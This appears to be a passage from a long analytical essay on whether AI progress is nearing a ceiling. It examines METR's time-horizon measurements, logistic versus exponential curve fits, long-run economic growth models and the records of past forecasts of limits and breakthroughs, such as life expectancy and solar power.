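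A limit on capability means AI can't do something, while a limit on the speed of effects means AI can do it but the results take time to reach people. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test it. If AI cuts discovery to a month, the first new drug still takes just over eight years to reach patients. But AI might also find a hundred promising drugs at once, and if hospitals could test them all at the same time, medicine would look very different after eight years, even with trials as long as before. The length of a trial delays the change, and the number of patients, doctors and laboratories limits its size.

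People can sometimes remove limits of this second kind. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could redesign clinical trials or accept more testing by computer simulation. They complain that sceptics often treat the slowness of trials as the end of the discussion. A forecaster who assumes that trials will always take eight years is making a prediction about regulators as well as about biology.

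The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Slow growth in national output does not show that AI has stopped improving, because companies may not have learned to use the models they already have. Similarly, record AI test scores do not show that hospitals or courts are about to change.

Kapoor and colleagues do have one doubt about capability, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with a clear measure of success and on open-ended ones. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers by leading AI agents. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a major conference. Workshops generally have lower standards than their host conferences, so the two results are compatible. They suggest that AI cannot yet reliably do open-ended research, but neither shows whether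 the weakness will last. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their trials with newer models.

### Transformation before the ceiling

The main reply to the near-limit case is that a technology can change the world before it levels off. The share of homes with electricity cannot exceed 100 percent. Rich countries came close to that limit decades ago, and by then electricity had changed how nearly everyone lived and worked.

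Eth and Davidson give an example in which AI research runs into diminishing returns from the start. They set r at 0.7 and suppose that software takes a month to double when AI first takes over the research. Each further doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The software still improves about 30-fold in less than a year. They roughly estimate that the best AI systems were improving at a similar yearly rate when they wrote, including gains from better hardware and higher spending. The improvement in their example would also start from systems that could already replace human AI researchers.

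Eth and Davidson accept that there must be a physical limit to what AI can do on a fixed amount of hardware, and that r would be zero at that limit. For much the same reason as Bostrom, they doubt that the limit is only slightly above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. Cunningham and colleagues similarly warn that acceleration might not last, but think even a temporary acceleration would be notable.

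In the discussion under *Summary*, one reader questioned Thorstad's insistence on sustained growth, asking why an intelligence explosion would have to last more than a few days. Another participant answered that a short one would resemble the growth of world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. This is a fair answer in a dispute about a singularity, but it is much less persuasive in one about transformative AI, because that change needs only to match the industrial revolution, which included this population growth.

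The reply still depends on how much improvement is enough, because a 30-fold gain in software would not produce 30 times as many clinical trials or power stations.

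## Whether past data can show a ceiling in advance

Nearly everyone agrees that a technology must level off somewhere, but data from the early part of its rise show very little about where, because growth towards a ceiling at first looks almost exactly like growth without one. Supporters of the far-limit hypothesis nonetheless cite an unbroken rise as evidence, and sceptics cite any year in which the rise slowed.

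### Why early growth looks the same

An exponential curve grows at a constant percentage rate. A logistic curve starts in the same way and then flattens towards a ceiling. Let K be the ceiling, r the initial growth rate, t the date, and m the date at which the logistic curve reaches half of K. The logistic curve L, and the exponential curve E that it follows at the start, are:

L = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

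E = K × e^(r(t − m))

Dividing L by E gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(t − m))), which is the same as 1 − L/K. It follows that:

(E − L) ÷ E = L ÷ K

The logistic curve therefore lies below the exponential by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling already reached. The gap is 10 percent at a tenth of the ceiling and 50 percent at half the ceiling. The halfway point is also the inflection point, where yearly gains begin to shrink.

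Suppose a technology's score would be 111 by now if it had grown exponentially. With a ceiling of 1,000, the score would be 100, and with a ceiling of a million, it would be just under 111. An analyst therefore has to distinguish 100 from 111 to find out whether the ceiling is ten times the present level or thousands of times.

A ceiling is hard to detect in advance with the main AI data, because the error in each measurement has usually been about a factor of two in either direction. The table assumes that errors of this size follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and that the analyst already knows the exponential curve exactly. Each Bayes factor shows how strongly a measurement that falls exactly on the correct curve favours that curve. The last column is for a technology that doubles every four months at first.

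| Share of the ceiling reached | Gap between the curves | Bayes factor from one measurement | Time until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.00 | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 1.05 | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 1.4 | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 6.8 | none |

A single measurement becomes informative around when the technology reaches the inflection point. More measurements help, but fifteen independent ones at a tenth of the ceiling would give a combined Bayes factor of only about 2. In practice, most measurements come from earlier years, when the gap between the curves was even smaller. The analyst also has to estimate the exponential from the same data, and fitting a slightly slower exponential can remove much of the gap.

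The Occam factor therefore imposes almost no penalty on a ceiling well above the present level. Some ceilings also lack the gradual slowdown that gives warning in a logistic curve. If progress depends on something that runs out suddenly, growth can stay exponential until the year it stops.

### METR's time horizons

The best-known data on AI progress come from METR, a research non-profit. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and estimates how each model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which its success rate is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to do a task of that length.

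In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, rising from a few seconds at most for GPT-2 to about an hour. An exponential curve fitted these figures much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says a logistic curve is a poor choice because growth has shown no sign of slowing. When the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small changes in them can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to distrust any fitted ceiling, but it is not evidence that the real one is far away.

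The individual measurements are rough. METR originally estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. One of the main researchers wrote in a note for METR that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He was more confident in the long-run trend, because a twofold error matters little when horizons have grown by a factor of thousands.

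Even the growth rate depends on the start date the analyst chooses. In early 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the trend. The doubling time was 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have had the same speed-up.

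### A ceiling fitted in February 2026

The most direct challenge to the exponential came from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, implying that progress had already begun to level off. Its mean squared error was 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential, which corresponds to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

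But the comparison that produced those two numbers favored the logistic curve. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counted equally for weak and strong models. Ge and colleagues fitted their logistic curve to the horizons in minutes and then compared both curves in minutes, a scale on which the early models hardly matter. Putting GPT-4's horizon at six seconds instead of about five minutes would add no more to the error than missing GPT-5's 138 minutes by 4 percent. The logistic curve also had three adjustable parameters, while the exponential had two, and each curve was tested only on models used to fit it.

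The extra parameter is the smallest of these problems. With 15 data points, BIC would penalize it by a factor of about 4. Someone who took the two errors at face value, and assumed bell-shaped errors in minutes, would calculate odds of about 160 million to 1 in favour of the logistic curve. The penalty is too small to correct such a large mistake about how the errors behave.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They say they aimed to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they don't offer the curve as a rigorous forecast. They also call continued exponential improvement plausible.

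The fitted curve can still be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The horizon was 94 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the fitted ceiling must have been between three and four hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the paper's data, was already above the fitted ceiling of three to four hours. METR's revised estimate for it was 5 hours 20 minutes, but the interval ran from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours, so the ceiling was still possible. METR published a result for the next Claude model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the paper appeared. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts its horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, so even the lower end is above the fitted ceiling.

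*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of roughly 16 hours in May 2026. METR warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length, so it built a harder set. Using these tasks, METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), measured horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Changing the tasks can shift an estimate considerably, and the revision in early 2026 raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. But 27 hours is roughly eight times the fitted ceiling, which is too large a difference for a change of tasks to explain.

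These results rule out a ceiling of three to four hours on this kind of task, but not a higher one. If the ceiling were 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, the best models would now be at a tenth of it and only 10 percent below the exponential curve. At the present rate, they would reach the inflection point in about a year. A logistic curve with a higher ceiling and a later midpoint would fit the new figures about as well as the old curve fitted the old ones.

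METR's original exponential also missed, in the other direction. A horizon of one hour in March 2025 that doubled every seven months would have reached about five hours by July 2026. METR's researchers had expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would reach it in the second half of 2027, though Lee notes that some of the apparent speed-up may be a statistical artefact. So even someone who is sure that no ceiling is near can draw different forecasts from the assumption that the trend will continue.

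### New methods and old trends

Ge and colleagues have a better argument than the fitted curve. They treat a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the training that teaches it to reason. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add. Suppose the basic model improves by 50 percent a year and then levels off, just as reasoning begins to improve by 50 percent a year. The product grows at a steady 50 percent, although each technology follows a logistic curve. When reasoning levels off too, growth ends unless something else takes over.

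They proved more generally that a product of any number of evenly spaced logistic curves rises until the last curve passes its inflection, and then flattens. They estimate the inflection at November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's original trend until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning.

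On this account, an unbroken exponential is not evidence against ceilings, because each method may have its own. A forecaster who extends the line is predicting that researchers will keep finding new methods in time. That may be reasonable, since they have often done so in the past decade, but it is a less simple prediction than the straight line on METR's chart makes it look.

METR's November 2026 update found rapid growth instead of a plateau. A defender of the two-part model could reply that there must have been another breakthrough, or that reasoning had more room to improve than the early data suggested. But if the model can explain any continued growth this way, its fit to past growth is weak evidence for it. Testing the model would require specifying in advance what counts as a breakthrough and how much growth to expect without one. Curve fitting cannot estimate the likelihood of another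 breakthrough, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

### What a longer horizon means

Finding a bend in a curve requires a scale on which equal distances mean roughly equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines whether METR's scale has this property. It uses the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Difficulty does rise steadily over most of the range, but tasks that take people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

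They do not dispute the exponential growth, and their corrections mainly affect models from around the time of GPT-4. The question of a ceiling depends on longer tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between length and difficulty must stay the same for those. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere beyond 30 hours, the horizon could level off while AI kept improving as fast as before. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, the horizon could jump without much improvement in AI.

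They also scored each model's ability directly, on a scale that doesn't use human time. After they stretched and shifted this scale to match METR's chart, the two agreed almost perfectly. Exponential growth in the time horizon therefore corresponds to roughly linear growth in ability, as their statistical model measures it. Whether AI progress is "exponential" depends on the units, and anyone who calls one of these descriptions simpler is partly choosing a scale.

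The human times are another source of error. METR averages the times of people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. For 29 percent of the tasks, it lacks usable measurements and relies on an expert's estimate or similar. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

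The difference arises because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. The dangerous errors are those that grow with the length of the task, since they could create a bend in the curve or hide one. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have used more skilled people for the harder tasks, though he could not test this. Those people would finish sooner, making the long tasks look shorter than they are and the growth in horizons look slower.

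One dispute is about whether METR's tasks resemble real work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared them with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own researchers' use of AI. In that data, the length of task on which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time was about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in AI's favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave lengths 41 and 33 times longer.

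Part of this gap comes from how task time is measured. METR's human testers come to a task with little background, like a new contractor, while an OpenAI researcher already knows the code and may finish the same task up to ten times faster. Naam grants this but notes that the gap is larger than tenfold. If it stayed at 33-fold, real work would lag the benchmark by a constant five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, because the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implies.

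OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports better results on longer tasks. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent. By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half the length. If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length they could manage at these modest success rates more than doubled in seven months. Together with Naam's comparison, this suggests that AI is completing longer tasks while remaining unreliable on short ones. It does not suggest a ceiling on what AI can do, though unreliability is a good reason to expect smaller effects than the benchmark implies.

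Different kinds of work may also have different ceilings. METR has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Its November update added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A sceptic could accept the whole exponential trend for checkable software tasks and still expect a near limit on work that needs judgment. The software data is not evidence for or against that view until someone shows how closely the two kinds of ability are connected.

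### World output and the choice of period

A longer record does not remove the problem. Estimates of world economic output go back thousands of years, and different periods suggest different curves.

| Period | What happened to growth | Curve that looks simplest | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1960 | Fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s | Flattening | Slower growth |
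| The past century | Averaged about 3% a year | Exponential | Output doubles every 23 years |
| The past 12,000 years | Rose from a tiny fraction of 1% a year | Hyperbolic | Infinite output within decades |

An economist who looks at the past century can reasonably treat 3 percent annual growth as the simple assumption, but that rate cannot have held for all of history. World output is now roughly $100 trillion a year. If it had always grown at 3 percent, it would have been one dollar about 1,100 years ago. Growth must have been much slower for most of the past, so a curve that fits the long record must have a growth rate that rises over time.

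David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted such a curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Leaving out the random shocks that he also modelled, the core of a hyperbolic curve is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Y is world output, and s and B are constants. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, as in the example of computer chips, and output reaches infinity on a definite date. The time left until that date is 1 ÷ (B × the present growth rate). With B at 0.5 and growth at 3 percent, that is about 67 years. Roodman's fit gave a median date of 2047.

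Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman did not think it would. He took the result as a sign that the economy of the past was unstable. He thought people should not dismiss another great acceleration, with AI the most plausible cause. In recent decades, however, the world economy has grown more slowly than the curve implies. The 1960 forecast that population would become infinite in 2026 used the same kind of curve.

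Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) criticised the long-run evidence. For most of the 12,000 years, the figures for population and living standards are little more than guesses. Garfinkel argued that they do not establish a steady acceleration before the industrial revolution. They are also compatible with millennia of slow growth followed by a single transition to a much faster rate. If growth followed that pattern rather than a smooth hyperbola, another acceleration would require another transition, and the old figures could not be used to predict its date.

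Both histories are simple. Roodman's applies one rule to the entire record, while Garfinkel's alternative has two periods of ordinary growth separated by an event. Using the longest record isn't neutral, because it gives weight to the worst data and to societies very unlike the present one. A short record has better data but may miss the slow changes that matter most over a century.

The causes of growth are a better guide. For most of history, higher output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. This feedback can produce hyperbolic growth, for the same reason that AI research accelerates when φ + λ is above 1. The feedback weakened in the twentieth century, when richer families began to have fewer children, which would explain why growth stopped accelerating. AI could restore it if companies could spend their extra output on more AI researchers.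 The hyperbola's relevance to 2050 therefore depends on how much of a researcher's work AI can take over, and ancient output figures contain no evidence about that.

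## How predicted limits and predicted breakthroughs have fared

A technology's past progress rarely shows where its limit is, but forecasters can also look at how similar predictions turned out. Experts have predicted limits and breakthroughs for more than a century, and some gave numbers and dates specific enough to check.

### Life expectancy

The best-documented predictions of a limit concern human life expectancy, the average age at death if people of every age kept dying at current rates. *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) compared the ceilings that experts had published with women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest each year. Life expectancy had not exceeded a few of the recent ceilings. It had exceeded the others, published between 1928 and 1990, an average of five years after publication.

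In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin estimated how low the death rate could go at each age and arrived at a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years, when the US figure was about 57. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already exceeded that maximum in 1921, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years, but Dublin had no data for New Zealand. In 1990 the public health researcher Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

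Both predictions made an exception for major breakthroughs, but both failed without one. People had exceeded Dublin's limit before he announced it, and Japanese women exceeded Olshansky's without any treatment that slows ageing.

Meanwhile, record life expectancy had risen almost in a straight line, by 0.243 years per year, from a little over 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan. Oeppen and Vaupel advised officials to base their forecasts on this trend, which would take the record to 100 in about 2060.

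The record has since fallen behind the line. According to *National Life Expectancy Lags Behind Benchmark Progress and the Role of Smoking*, it stood at 88 in 2019, when the line had reached about 89. In 2024 Olshansky analyzed data from 1990 to 2019 for eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* reports that gains had slowed markedly, and that only 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born there now can expect to reach 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would take a 20.3 percent cut in death rates, because preventing a death at 90 adds only a few years of life, while preventing a baby's death adds about eighty. Olshansky's number was wrong, but he was right that gains would slow. He told TIME, in *Don't Expect to Live Significantly Longer, at Least Not in This Century*, that his group had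 predicted in 1990 that the slowdown would start early in this century.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, grouped people in 23 rich countries by year of birth. In the leading country, average lifespan rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. If that had continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Using six forecasting methods, they projected gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, with no group reaching an average of 100.

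Because past forecasts had often been too low, Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose survival they could check. The errors could explain between 13 and 79 percent of the gap between the new forecasts and the old trend, depending on the method. But over half of the slowdown comes from deaths before age five, which the researchers did not have to forecast. So few young children now die in these countries that there is little left to gain.

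The slowdown is also uneven. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) compared 450 regions of Western Europe. The table gives the average yearly gain in life expectancy, in days.

| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy each year | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
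| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average of all regions | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Bonnet and colleagues take the steadier gains in the leading regions as a sign that further progress is possible. They link the overall slowdown to deaths between ages 55 and 74, which became more common in parts of Germany and France. That part of the slowdown does not look like a biological limit, since other regions did better. But Oeppen and Vaupel's line rises by 89 days a year for women, and women in the leading regions gained only about half that in the 2010s.

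None of this settles whether medicine could slow ageing itself. Olshansky and his co-authors say their limits "are not brick walls". The biologist William Mair, interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), says past data cannot show whether a treatment for ageing would break through those limits, because nobody was using one. In 2000 the ageing researcher Steven Austad bet Olshansky that someone already alive would reach 150, and he has not changed his mind. Both men agreed from the start that this would take a breakthrough.

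### Solar power and birth rates

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is well known for expecting solar power to level off. Its outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2015. The world added 50 gigawatts that year, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), from Greenpeace's news site Unearthed. In 2018 the agency's main scenario showed yearly additions declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). Yearly additions had passed 600 gigawatts by 2025.

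*A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA repeated the error by raising its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then drawing much the same flat line from there. The IEA says it meant these projections as scenarios showing where existing policies would lead, not as forecasts. That distinction is fair, but Carbon Brief found the same flatness in reports that the agency did present as forecasts. After the world added a record 153 gigawatts of renewable power in 2015, the IEA expected additions of 148, 134 and 131 gigawatts in the next three years.

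Øvrebø (2026), in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*, reports that the IEA expects solar additions to fall to 547 gigawatts in 2026, from 634 in 2025. This time the optimists were wrong. In early 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF had forecast 753 gigawatts for 2026, according to pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and by late November it expected 556.

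The main cause was a Chinese reform that made solar producers sell at market prices, which are low in sunny hours because solar power is plentiful. The head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, quoted in Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity for 1st time* (2026), mainly blamed grids that cannot carry the extra electricity. Politics and cost therefore set this limit rather than physics, since solar supplied only a little over 8 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

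The IEA now expects 632 gigawatts of new solar capacity in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. The industry group SolarPower Europe expects 864, according to RenewEconomy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). The IEA's record is still a reason to doubt another flat forecast, but a weaker one than in 2018, because low midday prices and crowded grids are now visible causes of a slowdown.

United Nations demographers made a similar mistake about birth rates. They repeatedly forecast that national declines would slow, but the declines continued, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog. South Korea's rate reached 0.72 children per woman in 2023 and has since risen slightly, while Colombia's and Chile's are still falling. A birth rate cannot go below zero, but the level where it settles depends on what families want and can afford.

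### Growth that stopped

The same essay includes a trend that did end. Aircraft speed records rose through several generations of engine, each with its own physical limit, and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, which an American spy plane, the SR-71, reached in 1976. The essay attributes the halt to the limits of that type of engine and a lack of will to develop a better one. A rocket plane, the X-15, had already shown in 1967 that physics allows about twice that speed, though a bomber had to carry it into the air first.

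Supersonic passenger flight ended for similar reasons. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but airlines flew only 14 of them. It used a great deal of fuel per passenger, and the United States had banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms. An investor who correctly predicted in 1965 that the technology would work, and therefore expected a large market, would have lost money.

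Energy use per person in the United States rose for generations, levelled off in the 1970s and has since fallen by about a fifth. Oil became much more expensive in 1973 and again in 1979, machines became more efficient, and some heavy industry moved abroad. The engineer J. Storrs Hall also blames regulation, particularly of nuclear power. Cost and politics set this limit too. Yet economic output per person, which people cared about more than energy use, has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

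### Famous mistakes

Popular writing about the future often relies on a few embarrassing quotations. In October 1903 the New York Times suggested that a flying machine might take between one and ten million years to develop, and the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and physicists achieved a nuclear chain reaction nine years later. Sceptics quote failed predictions of breakthroughs. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity too cheap to meter. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

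People remember these predictions because they failed so badly. The French Academy of Sciences announced in 1775 that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines, and no one has built a working one since, but hardly anyone quotes that announcement. People also don't collect the many correct predictions that some product would get cheaper.

A list of false declarations of impossibility doesn't show how often such declarations are wrong, because it leaves out the correct ones. If twenty were false out of 25, such declarations would be nearly worthless, but if twenty were false out of 2,000, they would be right 99 percent of the time. The list does show that eminent experts can be badly wrong, which neither side disputes.

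Oeppen and Vaupel's list is better evidence than the solar and birth-rate cases. They looked for published ceilings on a single quantity and acknowledged that some had not been exceeded, while the other cases come from people who were already arguing that forecasters expect limits too soon.

### Scored forecasts

A fairer test scores all of a forecaster's predictions. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. Richard Albright had a panel of judges assess the list for his paper *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). The judges found that fewer than half the forecasts had come true on time. In computing and communications, where Kahn and Wiener could extend a well-measured trend, about 80 percent had. Albright attributed this success to the long, steady fall in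 the cost of computing.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil also relied on that trend for the many predictions about 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book. He judged that 86 percent of his predictions for 2009 were correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong gave the same predictions to volunteers, who rated a little over 40 percent as true or mostly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, volunteers rated more than half of the predictions as plainly false. The gap between 86 and 40 percent is a reason not to rely on forecasters' grading of their own predictions. The 2019 results suggest that predictions become less accurate the further ahead they look, even when the underlying trend holds.

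These studies count a prediction that came true five years late as a failure, so they measure whether enthusiasts get dates right more than whether the technology eventually arrives. There are no comparable studies of sceptics, since few people publish long lists of things that will not happen by a certain year. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). He found that most old forecasts were too vague to score or gave no probabilities, and that little is known about how accurate forecasts are beyond ten years.

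### AI's own record

AI researchers made some of the most optimistic predictions. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell wrote that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. The chess prediction took until 1997 to come true. The clearest case of the second is the Navier-Stokes solution of 2026, 68 years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon added that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

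In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser found that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, although people often exaggerate it by quoting the boldest statements. After 1973, few experts said human-level AI might come soon, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about the commercial value of expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem.

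Contrary to a common complaint, AI researchers have not always said that human-level AI is twenty years away. The early optimists were wrong by decades, which is a good reason to distrust a confident date today. But they had no trend to extrapolate from. Simon was reasoning from a few programs that proved simple theorems and played weak chess, on computers far less powerful than a smartwatch.

Critics of the early optimism have a mixed record too. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly argued in the 1960s that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. He also mocked chess programs for playing weakly, and then lost a game to one in 1967.

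More recent predictions that progress would stall have done badly. In 2018 the researcher Filip Piekniewski declared that an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding, was well on its way. The psychologist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Late in 2024, several news reports said that larger models were bringing smaller gains. METR's time horizons then grew more than twentyfold between March 2025 and November 2026.

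Marcus has a partial defence. He argued that larger networks alone would not produce reliable reasoning, and developers did add other methods, such as training models to reason and letting them use tools. Models also still fail at some short tasks. But predicting that one method will stop producing gains is different from predicting that the field will stall, and readers who took the title as a forecast for AI as a whole were misled.

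Recent optimists have also been wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would clearly outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI became good at reading many kinds of scan, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who do much more than read scans. Hinton was wrong mainly about how AI's ability to read scans would affect the profession.

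In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters, who had no position to defend, to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks a year later. They expected 12.7 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3 percent. On a broad test of academic knowledge they expected 57.1 percent, and the actual score was 67.5 percent. Progress in recognising deliberately altered images was slower than they expected. Four benchmarks over one year are too few to establish a general bias, but the largest error was an underestimate.

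### How far the record supports either default

Predictions that a trend is about to level off, merely because it must eventually, have a poor record. Most such forecasts for life expectancy, solar power and AI were too early, sometimes by decades. Predictions that a particular breakthrough will arrive by a given date have an equally poor record. Both findings can hold because a trend can continue longer than forecasters expect without producing a specific technology, such as flying cars, on schedule.

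Forecasts of a slowdown look better when the forecaster can identify what is running out, such as child deaths left to prevent or sunny hours in which extra electricity is worth selling. But Dublin examined death rates age by age and still set his ceiling too low, because he had to guess how far each rate could fall. Demographers now, by contrast, can see that child mortality is close to zero.

For a trend whose causes nobody understands, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which is to expect it to last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version that the essay uses, a trend that is t years old has this chance of lasting at least s more years:

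chance of lasting s more years = t ÷ (t + s)

If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it is seven years old, and the rule gives it a 78 percent chance (7 ÷ 9) of lasting at least two more years and a 23 percent chance (7 ÷ 31) of lasting until 2050. Counting from 2012, when a deep learning system won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, raises the chance for 2050 to 37 percent. The rule therefore supports optimism about the next few models and scepticism about the middle of the century. It also leaves out everything people know about chips, budgets and algorithms.

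But a trend can transform society even if it ends before 2050. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 2,700 in two more years, more than a year of full-time work. That would be a very large change if the horizon carried over to ordinary jobs, but none of these historical cases can show whether it would.

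## Who has to prove what in an argument

When neither the data nor the record of past forecasts settles a dispute about a technology, people often argue about who has to prove what. Courts have detailed rules for this. Philosophers and theorists of argument have proposed rules for everyone else, but under most of them a debater can shift the burden of proof to the other side by rewording the claim.

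### Rules for placing the burden

The most common rule is that whoever asserts something must prove it. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, shows that its effect depends on the kind of disagreement. In what he calls a dispute, two people defend contradictory claims and have an equal burden. In a weaker kind of disagreement, one person defends a claim and the other only doubts it, so the whole burden falls on the first. Bodlović (2020) agrees that the burden is equal when both people hold a position, unless one of them is challenging a presumption.

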